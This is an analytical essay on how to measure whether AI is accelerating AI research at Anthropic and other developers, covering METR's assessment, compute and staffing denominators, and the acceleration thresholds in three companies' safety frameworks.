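| Points per year from everything else | 6 | 20 | 3.3x |
| Total | 15 | 29 | 1.9x |

In this example, compute accounts for none of the acceleration but almost a third of the year's progress. If Anthropic's training compute had stopped growing and everything else had continued, the models would have gained 20 points, or 1.3 times the old rate, instead of 29. Because compute adds nothing to the acceleration, everything else must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Even if compute supplied only three points a year, the rest would have had to speed up 2.2x.

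"Everything else" includes staff, data, compute for experiments and the use of AI. An increase in any of these could help explain the acceleration. METR could look at headcount directly, but compute is harder to assess because training is only one of its uses in research. A developer whose training runs grow at a steady rate can still run many more experiments, and so find more improvements. It can also move compute from safety research to capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

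Tom's Hardware estimated from the prospectus that Anthropic's spending on research compute rose 4.9-fold, which shows how much these other uses could matter. Dividing the 1.9x acceleration by that growth gives 0.39x, so progress per dollar of research compute fell by about 61% while progress per calendar year almost doubled. The 4.9x doesn't contradict METR, since spending may have been growing just as fast the year before, and steady growth can't explain why progress sped up. But it does make it harder to dismiss the finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

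METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Unlike the slope, this number is not a measurement, and METR stresses that it is uncertain. AI was mostly assisting researchers, and METR heard that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

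The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, removing AI would eliminate 80% of the extra progress and leave 1.2 times the old rate. The AI-attributable acceleration is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67x. The next table shows the same calculation for the other rates METR considers possible, and for a smaller AI share.

| Total acceleration | AI's share of it | Rate without AI | AI-attributable acceleration |
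|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.06x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.5x | 1.33x |
| 2x | 80% | 1.2x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 80% | 1.4x | 2.14x |

These figures leave out the help AI already gave before October 2025, so AI's full effect would be somewhat larger. The first row happens to match the 1.23x implied by OpenAI's survey of what staff would trade for their agents, though the survey covered a different company and used a very different method.

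METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first turned upwards. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026. If those other causes have persisted while AI's contribution has grown, the slope should have become steeper during the year. A constant slope would mean that the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. A single straight line through the whole period can't distinguish these cases. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, but most of it isn't public.

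*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that began in 2024 and took up METR's report in November 2026, offers the best rival explanation. It notes that the industry's best scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that this change came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. So perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

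This is a serious objection because Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A delayed boost of that size could account for the whole 1.9x. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the slope high since then. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear after its break, so a new training method can apparently sustain a faster pace without help from steadily improving agents. METR's counter-evidence would have to come from its internal data on algorithms and training, much of which Anthropic redacted. Future results would favour nostalgebraist's explanation if the slope settles at the new rate, and METR's if it steepens as agents improve.

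Naam makes a related point, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A developer that starts ten points behind and draws level in a year, while the frontier advances 15 points, gains 25 points. If it had been advancing 15 points a year before, that looks like an acceleration of 1.67x, but the faster pace can't last once it has caught up. Anthropic has now reached the frontier, so its scores over the next year should be better evidence of how much of its acceleration came from catching up than those of the past year.

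### Twelve times the person, twice the company

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as an acceleration of the company.

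In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers about their own productivity. A few extreme answers can also dominate an average. If nine people say 3x and one says 93x, the mean is 12x.

Even if every answer were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. If compute stays the same and staff have a weight of 0.41, as in OpenAI's survey, making staff 12 times as productive speeds up research as a whole by 12^0.41, or 2.8x.

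The polls and the index also use different baselines. Staff compared themselves with having no AI, while METR compared Anthropic with an earlier period, when its staff already used some AI. If AI had already doubled their productivity by then, their productivity has since risen only sixfold, which gives 2.1x with the same weight.

That is surprisingly close to METR's figure, but it is weak evidence for the 12x because other assumptions also fit. For example, each person would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to produce the 1.67x that METR guesses is due to AI, and that is close to the median of 4x in Anthropic's March poll. Progress also gets harder, so research that is 2.1 times as fast would probably yield less than 2.1 times as many points.

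Faster research also takes time to improve models. A model that finished training in October contains ideas that people developed over the preceding months, often with weaker agents. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between staff getting a new model and their work with it having an effect. If the 12x were real, some of its benefit would appear only in models that Anthropic hasn't trained yet. The AECI trend since October 2025 covers a whole year, during most of which staff reported smaller gains.

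### Released and unreleased models

The case for a lasting acceleration is weaker if only Anthropic's released models are counted. thezvi notes that their scores could be read as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR also had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7x, and that METR's figure of 1.9x is higher because it includes data from new unreleased models.

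Future progress depends on whether a developer's recent gains came from a one-time jump or a faster trend. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year, then gets an extra 14 from one unusually large model. Its progress that year is 29 points, or 1.9 times the old rate, but the next year it returns to 15. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the trend. However, the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is one person's fit to a redrawn chart with few models, but it falls within METR's range and shows that the scores can be explained without a doubling of the underlying pace.

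Unreleased models also need dates that are comparable with those of released ones, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. If a chart dated the newest models by the end of their training and all older ones by their release two months later, a gain that appeared to take 12 months would have taken 14. Correcting the dates would reduce an acceleration of 1.9x to about 1.6x.

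### Tasks that are easy to check

METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, since a developer can automatically reward the model for a correct result. A company could therefore double its rate of progress on the index while its models improve much more slowly at choosing research questions or managing a long project. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because it found signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

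Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, capability scores predict task lengths 33 times as long as those he estimates for OpenAI and 41 times as long as those he estimates for Google. A constant gap would not undermine METR's result, because benchmarks that always overstated task length by the same factor would still give the correct growth rate. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict.

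Still, that evidence is about OpenAI, and not all of OpenAI's data suggest slow progress. Its agents' reported success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled between March and October. Naam says Anthropic has not released data of similar detail and quality, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the company METR studied. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress in the following weeks.

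## A compute-rich and a talent-rich developer under each denominator

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but comparing one developer with another is harder because developers combine people and chips in different proportions. A compute-rich developer has a lot of research compute per researcher, while a talent-rich one has many researchers, or unusually strong ones, relative to its research compute.

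Two hypothetical developers each pay $1 million a year for a researcher and $20,000 a year for an accelerator. In the first year, Developer A is compute-rich, with 200 accelerators per researcher, while Developer B is talent-rich, with 50.

| | A, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 1 | B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| Accelerators | 200,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
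| Research spending | $5.0bn | $13.2bn | $0.40bn | $0.45bn |
| Units of progress | 20 | 60 | 3 | 6 |

Dividing progress by each input gives these results:

| Progress divided by | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, growth | B, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undivided) | 20 | 3 | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| Researchers | 0.020 | 0.015 | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 10,000 accelerators | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0x | 1.6x |
| $1bn | 4.0 | 7.5 | 1.14x | 1.78x |

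In the first year, A makes a third more progress per researcher than B, but it gives each researcher four times as many accelerators, so its progress per accelerator is only a third of B's. Each researcher, together with their share of the accumulated accelerators, costs A $5 million a year and B $2 million, so B also makes more progress per dollar.

The growth figures reverse for a similar reason. A tripled its output with only 20% more researchers, which makes them look 2.5 times as productive. But it also tripled its accelerators, so output per accelerator didn't change. Accelerators were four fifths of A's first-year budget, so its spending grew almost as fast as its output. B doubled its output with the same staff and a quarter more accelerators. Someone who saw only the per-researcher figures would think A's research methods were improving faster, when A may simply have bought more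 accelerators.

In this example, the developer with the higher level under a given denominator also has the faster growth, but that is a coincidence. If A had hired 800 more researchers instead of 200, its output per researcher in the second year would still have been higher than B's (0.033 against 0.030), but that ratio would have grown only 1.67x, against 2.0x for B.

B's small size doesn't cause any of these reversals. If B had ten times the staff, chips and output in both years, its output per researcher, per accelerator and per dollar would be the same.

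### One denominator for all inputs

Each of the single-input figures credits one input with work that the other helped to do. Economists usually prefer to divide by a composite input, which is an index of all research inputs that weights each one by its share of cost. With only staff and compute, the formula is

growth of composite input = (growth of staff)^s × (growth of compute)^(1 − s)

where s is the staff's share of research spending. Staff took 20% of A's first-year budget and 50% of B's:

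- A: 1.2^0.2 × 3^0.8 = 2.50, and 3 ÷ 2.50 = 1.20x
- B: 1^0.5 × 1.25^0.5 = 1.12, and 2 ÷ 1.12 = 1.79x

These results are close to the per-dollar figures only because prices in the example never change. If the cost of an accelerator had halved in the second year, A's bill would have been $7.2 billion and its per-dollar figure would have risen to 2.08x. Its composite figure would still be 1.20x, because A used the same people and chips. Unlike the per-researcher and per-compute figures, the composite also barely changes when a developer replaces a few employees with agents that cost the same.

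A company could calculate its composite input from three of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose: researcher headcount, the breakdown of compute by use, and the capital share of research spending. Outsiders often lack at least one of them. For example, Epoch AI can separate staff costs from other spending at the small developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic.

Prices still matter because they determine the weights, and developers don't all pay the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Google DeepMind pays under $8,700 a year for the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, because it mostly uses Google's own chips and pays no profit margin to a cloud company. At that price, A's first-year budget would be $2.74 billion and its output per $1 billion would be 7.3, almost the same as B's 7.5. A's composite figure would rise to 1.40x, because compute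 would have a smaller weight.

One developer can also pay different prices for similar compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on its more expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. If that capacity cost twice as much as it would have under longer contracts, Anthropic paid a premium of $2.5 billion. An index based on quantities would exclude this premium, but a per-dollar figure would count it as additional input.

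### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights can decide which developer comes out ahead. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) explain the long-run growth of AI research using a composite input that gives computing power a weight of about 0.20. They base this on the share of income that American research organisations don't spend on payroll, which is about 0.45 for the whole American economy. At the lower weight, doubling computing power raises output by only 15%, which would explain why AI papers and patents doubled in number every ten years while computing power doubled every two.

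Today's AI developers spend a much larger share of their money on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion (42%) on compute. The next table applies different weights to the two invented developers.

| Weight on compute | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 for both, as in American research organisations | 2.08x | 1.91x |
| 0.42 for both, as at OpenAI in 2025 | 1.70x | 1.82x |
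| 0.80 for both, A's own share | 1.20x | 1.67x |
| 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, their own shares | 1.20x | 1.79x |

A leads if the common weight on compute is below about 0.32. That seems implausibly low for a frontier developer today, so we can be fairly confident that B leads, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

It is also odd that A and B have different compute shares. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so two developers that use the same methods, pay the same prices and minimise their costs would spend the same fraction of their budgets on compute. B may work differently from A, or it may have wanted more chips than it could get. If it was short of chips, an extra accelerator would be worth more to B than it costs, and a compute weight of 0.50 would be too low. When a developer's shares change quickly, economists often average the two years' weights, which would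 lower A's figure from 1.20x to 1.14x.

The weights so far add up to one, which assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output. If researchers duplicate each other's work, the weights might add up to only 0.75, and doubling both inputs would raise output by 1.68x. A's figure would then be 1.51x and B's 1.84x. A's figure changes more because its inputs grew more. Returns to scale can't be calculated from accounts, so the composite figure is least certain for the developers that are expanding fastest.

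### What remains is not all AI

Even with perfect weights, the composite figure doesn't isolate the acceleration due to AI, because it includes every cause of growth other than the inputs in the index, such as better data, better management, more experienced staff, ideas from other companies and luck. Suppose a method published elsewhere multiplied B's output by 1.4 in the second year. Dividing B's 1.79x by 1.4 leaves only 1.28x for everything else, including AI.

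Errors in measuring the inputs also end up in the remainder. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI research uses a constant share of America's computing power. But they note that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which suggests that AI's share rose a lot. They also find that their model would fit progress on benchmarks better if it assumed faster growth in AI compute. So part of what looked like rising productivity was probably uncounted compute.

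The composite can hide some of AI's contribution too. If agents are so useful that A buys another 100,000 accelerators to run them, the index counts those accelerators like any others, and the remainder includes only what the agents achieve beyond the usual return on compute.

### Where real developers stand

Public data on real developers mostly cover whole companies, not just their research. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025, including compute for serving customers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.

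| Developer | All compute, December 2025 | 90% range | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25–2.19m | About 0.9m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01–2.55m | Around 1m, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84–1.72m | About 0.7m, if split like spending |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61–1.64m | Not separated |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62m | 0.55–0.70m | Not separated |

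Only OpenAI's research figure has much support, since it follows from the reported split of the company's compute spending. Epoch AI bases its DeepMind figure on an item in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That item mainly covers shared AI research but also includes philanthropy, legal costs and staff pay. The Anthropic figure is the company's total compute multiplied by 60%, the share of its 2025 compute spending that reportedly went to research. If these figures are about right, the three developers are closer in research compute than in total compute.

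Total compute can also be a poor guide to growth in research compute. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5x in 2025, but a larger share of it went to customers than the year before. If research took 74% of the total at the end of 2024, in line with its share of that year's spending, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.2x. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 imply that total compute grew about 3.8x at Google DeepMind and 5.7x at Anthropic, though the ranges are wide.

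How far Anthropic was behind OpenAI in compute in 2025 depends on the unit. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud compute that year, but at year-end it had 68% as many H100-equivalents and about 74% as much electrical power. If the two had made equal progress, Anthropic would look 1.4 times as productive as OpenAI per unit of power and 2.4 times as productive per dollar. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have cheaper but less power-efficient chips, or may have added most of its capacity late in the year. The power figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it may be biased.

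Anthropic's prospectus gives the firmest staff count, about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That count includes people who do no research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which annualizes to about $7.5 million per employee. This is already above A's first-year figure of $4 million per researcher. If two thirds of the compute and one third of the employees were for research, the figure would be about $15 million per researcher. By this measure Anthropic is very compute-rich, partly because it paid so much for short-term capacity.

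Anthropic is also becoming more compute-rich, though less quickly than A. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee over 12 months rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Revenue in the 12 months to September 2025 was probably just under $3 billion, which at $1.4 million per employee implies a staff of about 2,000 at the time. The staff has therefore grown about 2.6x in a year. Epoch AI says compute spending is growing 4x a year, so compute spending per employee is growing about 1.5x.

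Anthropic's code per engineer was 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mint, compared with the eightfold rise Anthropic reported for the second quarter. METR found that progress had only about doubled, so code seems to have become an even worse proxy for research.

Google DeepMind looks more talent-rich than OpenAI. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, but far fewer than DeepMind. By Epoch AI's median estimates, DeepMind had slightly less compute than OpenAI three months later, so it probably had less compute per employee. The difference per researcher may be larger still because, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, OpenAI's headcount includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. However, the headcount of a company's AI division may leave out some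 people who work on AI, and companies outsource different amounts of work. Media reports and market research firms have also differed by about a factor of two in their estimates of OpenAI's total headcount since 2024.

Meta wants to be compute-rich. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that Meta Superintelligence Labs would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". It is hard to tell whether it does, because Epoch AI estimates that between 33% and 80% of Meta's own AI compute went to the laboratory, and Meta used the rest to recommend posts and choose advertisements. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five and has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so counting all the chips it owns would overstate its research input.

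DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, isn't among the five companies in Epoch AI's estimates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that it isn't based in a place with strong public reporting requirements. Z.ai is easier to compare because it has gone public. The research compute it disclosed cost less than a twenty-seventh of what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Z.ai's figure covers an earlier period, but the comparison gives an idea of how small a developer can be and still release widely used models.

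### Size, luck and timing

Small developers produce fewer results, so their acceleration figures depend more on luck. Suppose each unit of progress is one discovery, and discoveries arrive at random. B made nine in two years. Even at a constant underlying rate, there would be a 25% chance that at least six of them came in the second year. For A, the chance that at least 60 out of 80 came in the second year would be less than one in 100,000.

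The timing of one discovery can also reverse the ranking. If B had made one of its six second-year discoveries a few weeks earlier, in the first year, its annual output would have risen from four to five instead of from three to six. Its composite figure would then have been 1.12x instead of 1.79x, which is below A's 1.20x. Averaging over several years would help, but a new company doesn't have several years of results, and the technology may have changed by the time it does.

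Large developers have advantages that don't show up in their staff or chip counts. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that they can use their newest models before outsiders get them and can afford to run them heavily. If A's new agents make research 20% faster, A gets the benefit months before B can buy access, and B then pays list prices that may be several times what the agents cost A to run. Part of A's lead that year would come from having the agents earlier. Mink acknowledges that OpenAI's figures don't measure any such lead over its competitors.

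OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring agents takes about 20% as much compute as running them, though this varies widely. A developer that used 30% of its research compute for agents and monitored all of them would need another 6% for monitoring. This would lower its measured output per unit of compute, although the monitoring may prevent expensive accidents.

### Borrowed progress

B may also owe some of its progress to A. Small developers can read published methods, build on models that anyone can download, and train their own models on the outputs of better models. None of this requires the staff and compute that went into the original discoveries, so a developer that borrows heavily looks very productive per researcher, per chip and per dollar.

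Other AI developers could be borrowing substantially from Anthropic by training models on Claude's answers. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus estimates that 5–7% of the company's 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including such developers. That would be about $1.7–2.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. Some of this revenue came from customers who broke the terms in other ways, so the figure is an upper limit on what these developers paid, but the answers may have been worth more to them.

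Borrowed progress distorts B's growth figures only if its share of the total changes. If B borrowed half of its progress in both years, its own output doubled, from 1.5 to 3 units, and all its growth figures are correct. But if it borrowed nothing in the first year and three of its six units in the second, its own output stayed at three units. Its composite figure for that output would be 0.89x, a slight slowdown.

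A developer behind the frontier can also speed up simply because the frontier does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In October, Epoch AI found that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. A developer that stays exactly four months behind will double its rate of progress four months after the frontier does, even if its own researchers work no faster and use no AI. If its staff and compute grow as before, its composite figure will also rise.

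## Acceleration thresholds in three developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous levels of AI capability and the safeguards the company intends to have when a model reaches them. All three frameworks include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. None of these thresholds divides by a composite input. Their denominators differ, so the same model can meet one company's threshold but not another's.

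### The wordings

The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. For Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it follows *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which described the policy in November 2026.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Denominator | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
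| OpenAI, Critical | The model brings about a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Calendar time | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any team of AI researchers at about the same total cost | Dollars | A human team |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster | Calendar time | Historical rates |
| Anthropic, replacement | A model could stand in for all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Dollars | Present staff |
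| Anthropic, acceleration | Two years of baseline progress in one, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain | Calendar time, with attribution | Progress without significant help from AI |

OpenAI has come close to testing its High threshold directly. In the poll it reported in November, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Taken at face value, that result puts the model over the threshold. The survey of what staff would trade for their agents suggests a slightly lower value. Giving up 40% of headcount to keep the agents implies that they are worth about two thirds of a person for each person who remains. Both results can be right if a mid-career engineer adds less to a team than its average member does.

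For the Critical threshold, OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster time. This implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks, five times as long. A generation has no fixed size, so OpenAI could reach the threshold by releasing models in smaller steps, or miss it by saving up improvements for larger ones. The faster pace must also last several months, so OpenAI could confirm that it had crossed the threshold only months after the speedup began. Perhaps for that reason, a superhuman research agent also counts as Critical, whatever the pace.

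Google DeepMind's automation threshold depends on whether "any" team means one team or every team. AI could meet the first reading by automating the team whose work is easiest to automate, but would meet the second only after automating the team whose work is hardest. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code, so the two readings could be met years apart. The acceleration threshold gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rates.

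Anthropic's threshold is more specific and has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the pace of the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The second condition takes account of staff and compute, roughly as a composite input does by weighting them.

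### An agent at five times the cost

Suppose an agent can do all the work of a ten-person team but costs $15 million a year, while the team's salaries total $3 million. The agent would fail Google DeepMind's automation test, which requires comparable cost, but could still pass OpenAI's High test, which has no cost limit. If ten researchers shared the agent, each would have the equivalent of an assistant costing $1.5 million a year, or about $4,100 a day. By comparison, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 of inference a day in October, at list prices.

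The factor of five depends on the accounting. If each team member also receives $900,000 a year in shares, the team costs $12 million and the agent only 1.25 times as much. If the $15 million is at list prices and the developer runs its own model for 15% of list price, as Anthropic does on average, the agent costs $2.25 million, less than the team's salaries alone. An "all-inclusive" cost presumably covers shares, but the phrase doesn't specify how a company should price its own tokens. A model can also cross a threshold set in dollars long after its release, because chips got cheaper or salaries rose.

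An agent would pass Google DeepMind's automation test if it did a team's work at no greater cost. If the company then dismissed the team, research would go no faster, and the agent would not cross any threshold based on calendar time.

The next table puts the numerical thresholds on one scale, assuming that compute is fixed, staff have the weight of 0.41 implied by OpenAI's survey, and an assistant adds as much as a researcher.

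| Threshold | Increase in research labour | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 2x | 1.33x |
| Anthropic, acceleration | 5.4x | 2x |
| OpenAI, Critical | 51x | 5x |

On these assumptions, a model would cross OpenAI's High threshold well before Anthropic's, and Anthropic's long before OpenAI's Critical one. If compute and labour are complements, adding labour alone may not be enough to reach the last two. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same weights, adding agents could not make research more than 1.7 times as fast unless the developer also got more compute or learnt more from each experiment.

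### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Effective training compute grows when a developer trains with more compute or uses compute more efficiently. The second threshold was two years' worth of this growth in a single year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that rate at roughly 35x a year, so the threshold was 35 squared, or about 1,000x.

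That definition counted growth from any source. If better methods usually contributed 10x and more compute 3.5x, a developer that increased its training compute 100-fold in a year would have reached 1,000x with no help from AI. The definition also applied to the world's most capable model, which might have belonged to a competitor. The present wording fixes both problems, but its baseline is harder to check. Outsiders can estimate how fast effective compute grew from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing now without AI.

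In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the newer wording is harder to parse but fine. thezvi's larger worry is that developers will change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, even though a commitment made in advance is meant to hold in those cases too.

### METR's objections in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

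METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found the survey too weak for that purpose. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 49% or at zero.

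Five participants at first gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR also pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

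METR's most relevant objection, which concerns the denominator, was that AI could dramatically speed up progress before it could fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could be far faster even though people would still have to choose the direction. A survey about replacing people can't rule out such a speedup. METR recommended that Anthropic also track leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

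METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

By August Anthropic was addressing the pace of research directly. In its next risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, it estimated that the pace had less than doubled. Zinner notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

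Model 2, an internal model in that report, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, a gap that thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The step between the two models would therefore count as large under a threshold based on replacing researchers but very small under one based on AECI points per year. The substitution test may be noisy, however, since the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5.

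METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, the same day as its wider assessment. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

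Anthropic's own position changed quickly in the autumn. The September figure below comes from thezvi and the November entries from Zinner.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5x, but no sustained doubling |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
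| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, on the basis of what it expects |

Between the first and second amendments, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, but based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that this conclusion is compatible with the Mythos 5.2 card, because the card concerns a single model.

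Anthropic announced the determination in a stock-market filing, before the promised analysis of its own progress, which ETV Bharat reported would include where the company stood against the policy. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its redactions had also kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, so outsiders have little basis for judging the expectation.

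### Baseline and attribution

METR's two estimates of Anthropic's pace, 1.97x and 1.9x, are nearly the same, but their interpretation depends on the baseline. The next table divides the recent pace of 29 AECI points a year by three possible baselines.

| Baseline | Points a year | Recent pace ÷ baseline | Pace needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's record before October 2025 | 15 | 1.93x | 30 |
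| Anthropic today without AI, if AI causes 80% of the acceleration | 17.8 | 1.63x | 35.6 |
| A more typical earlier rate, assumed | 20 | 1.45x | 40 |

Against the first baseline, Anthropic is so close to a doubling that measurement error could determine whether it has reached one, but against the third it is well short. If Anthropic requires a doubling against both of the baselines in its policy, the threshold is twice the higher one. The result also depends on whether past progress means Anthropic's or the industry's, since METR's estimate is much lower when it includes models from all developers.

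None of the three ratios reaches two, so it matters that the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. If Anthropic judges by the AECI, its determination implies that it expects at least 30 points a year, and perhaps 36 or 40. Waiting for an observed doubling would also have a drawback, because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind them is finished.

Whether AI has sped up research enough to meet a threshold depends partly on the threshold's wording. If Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.33x if AI caused half of the increase, or 1.67x if it caused the 80% that METR guesses. Either figure could satisfy a condition that AI plausibly accounts for a "substantial part" of the increase, but not the stricter version Anthropic has tracked, which requires a doubling due to AI alone.

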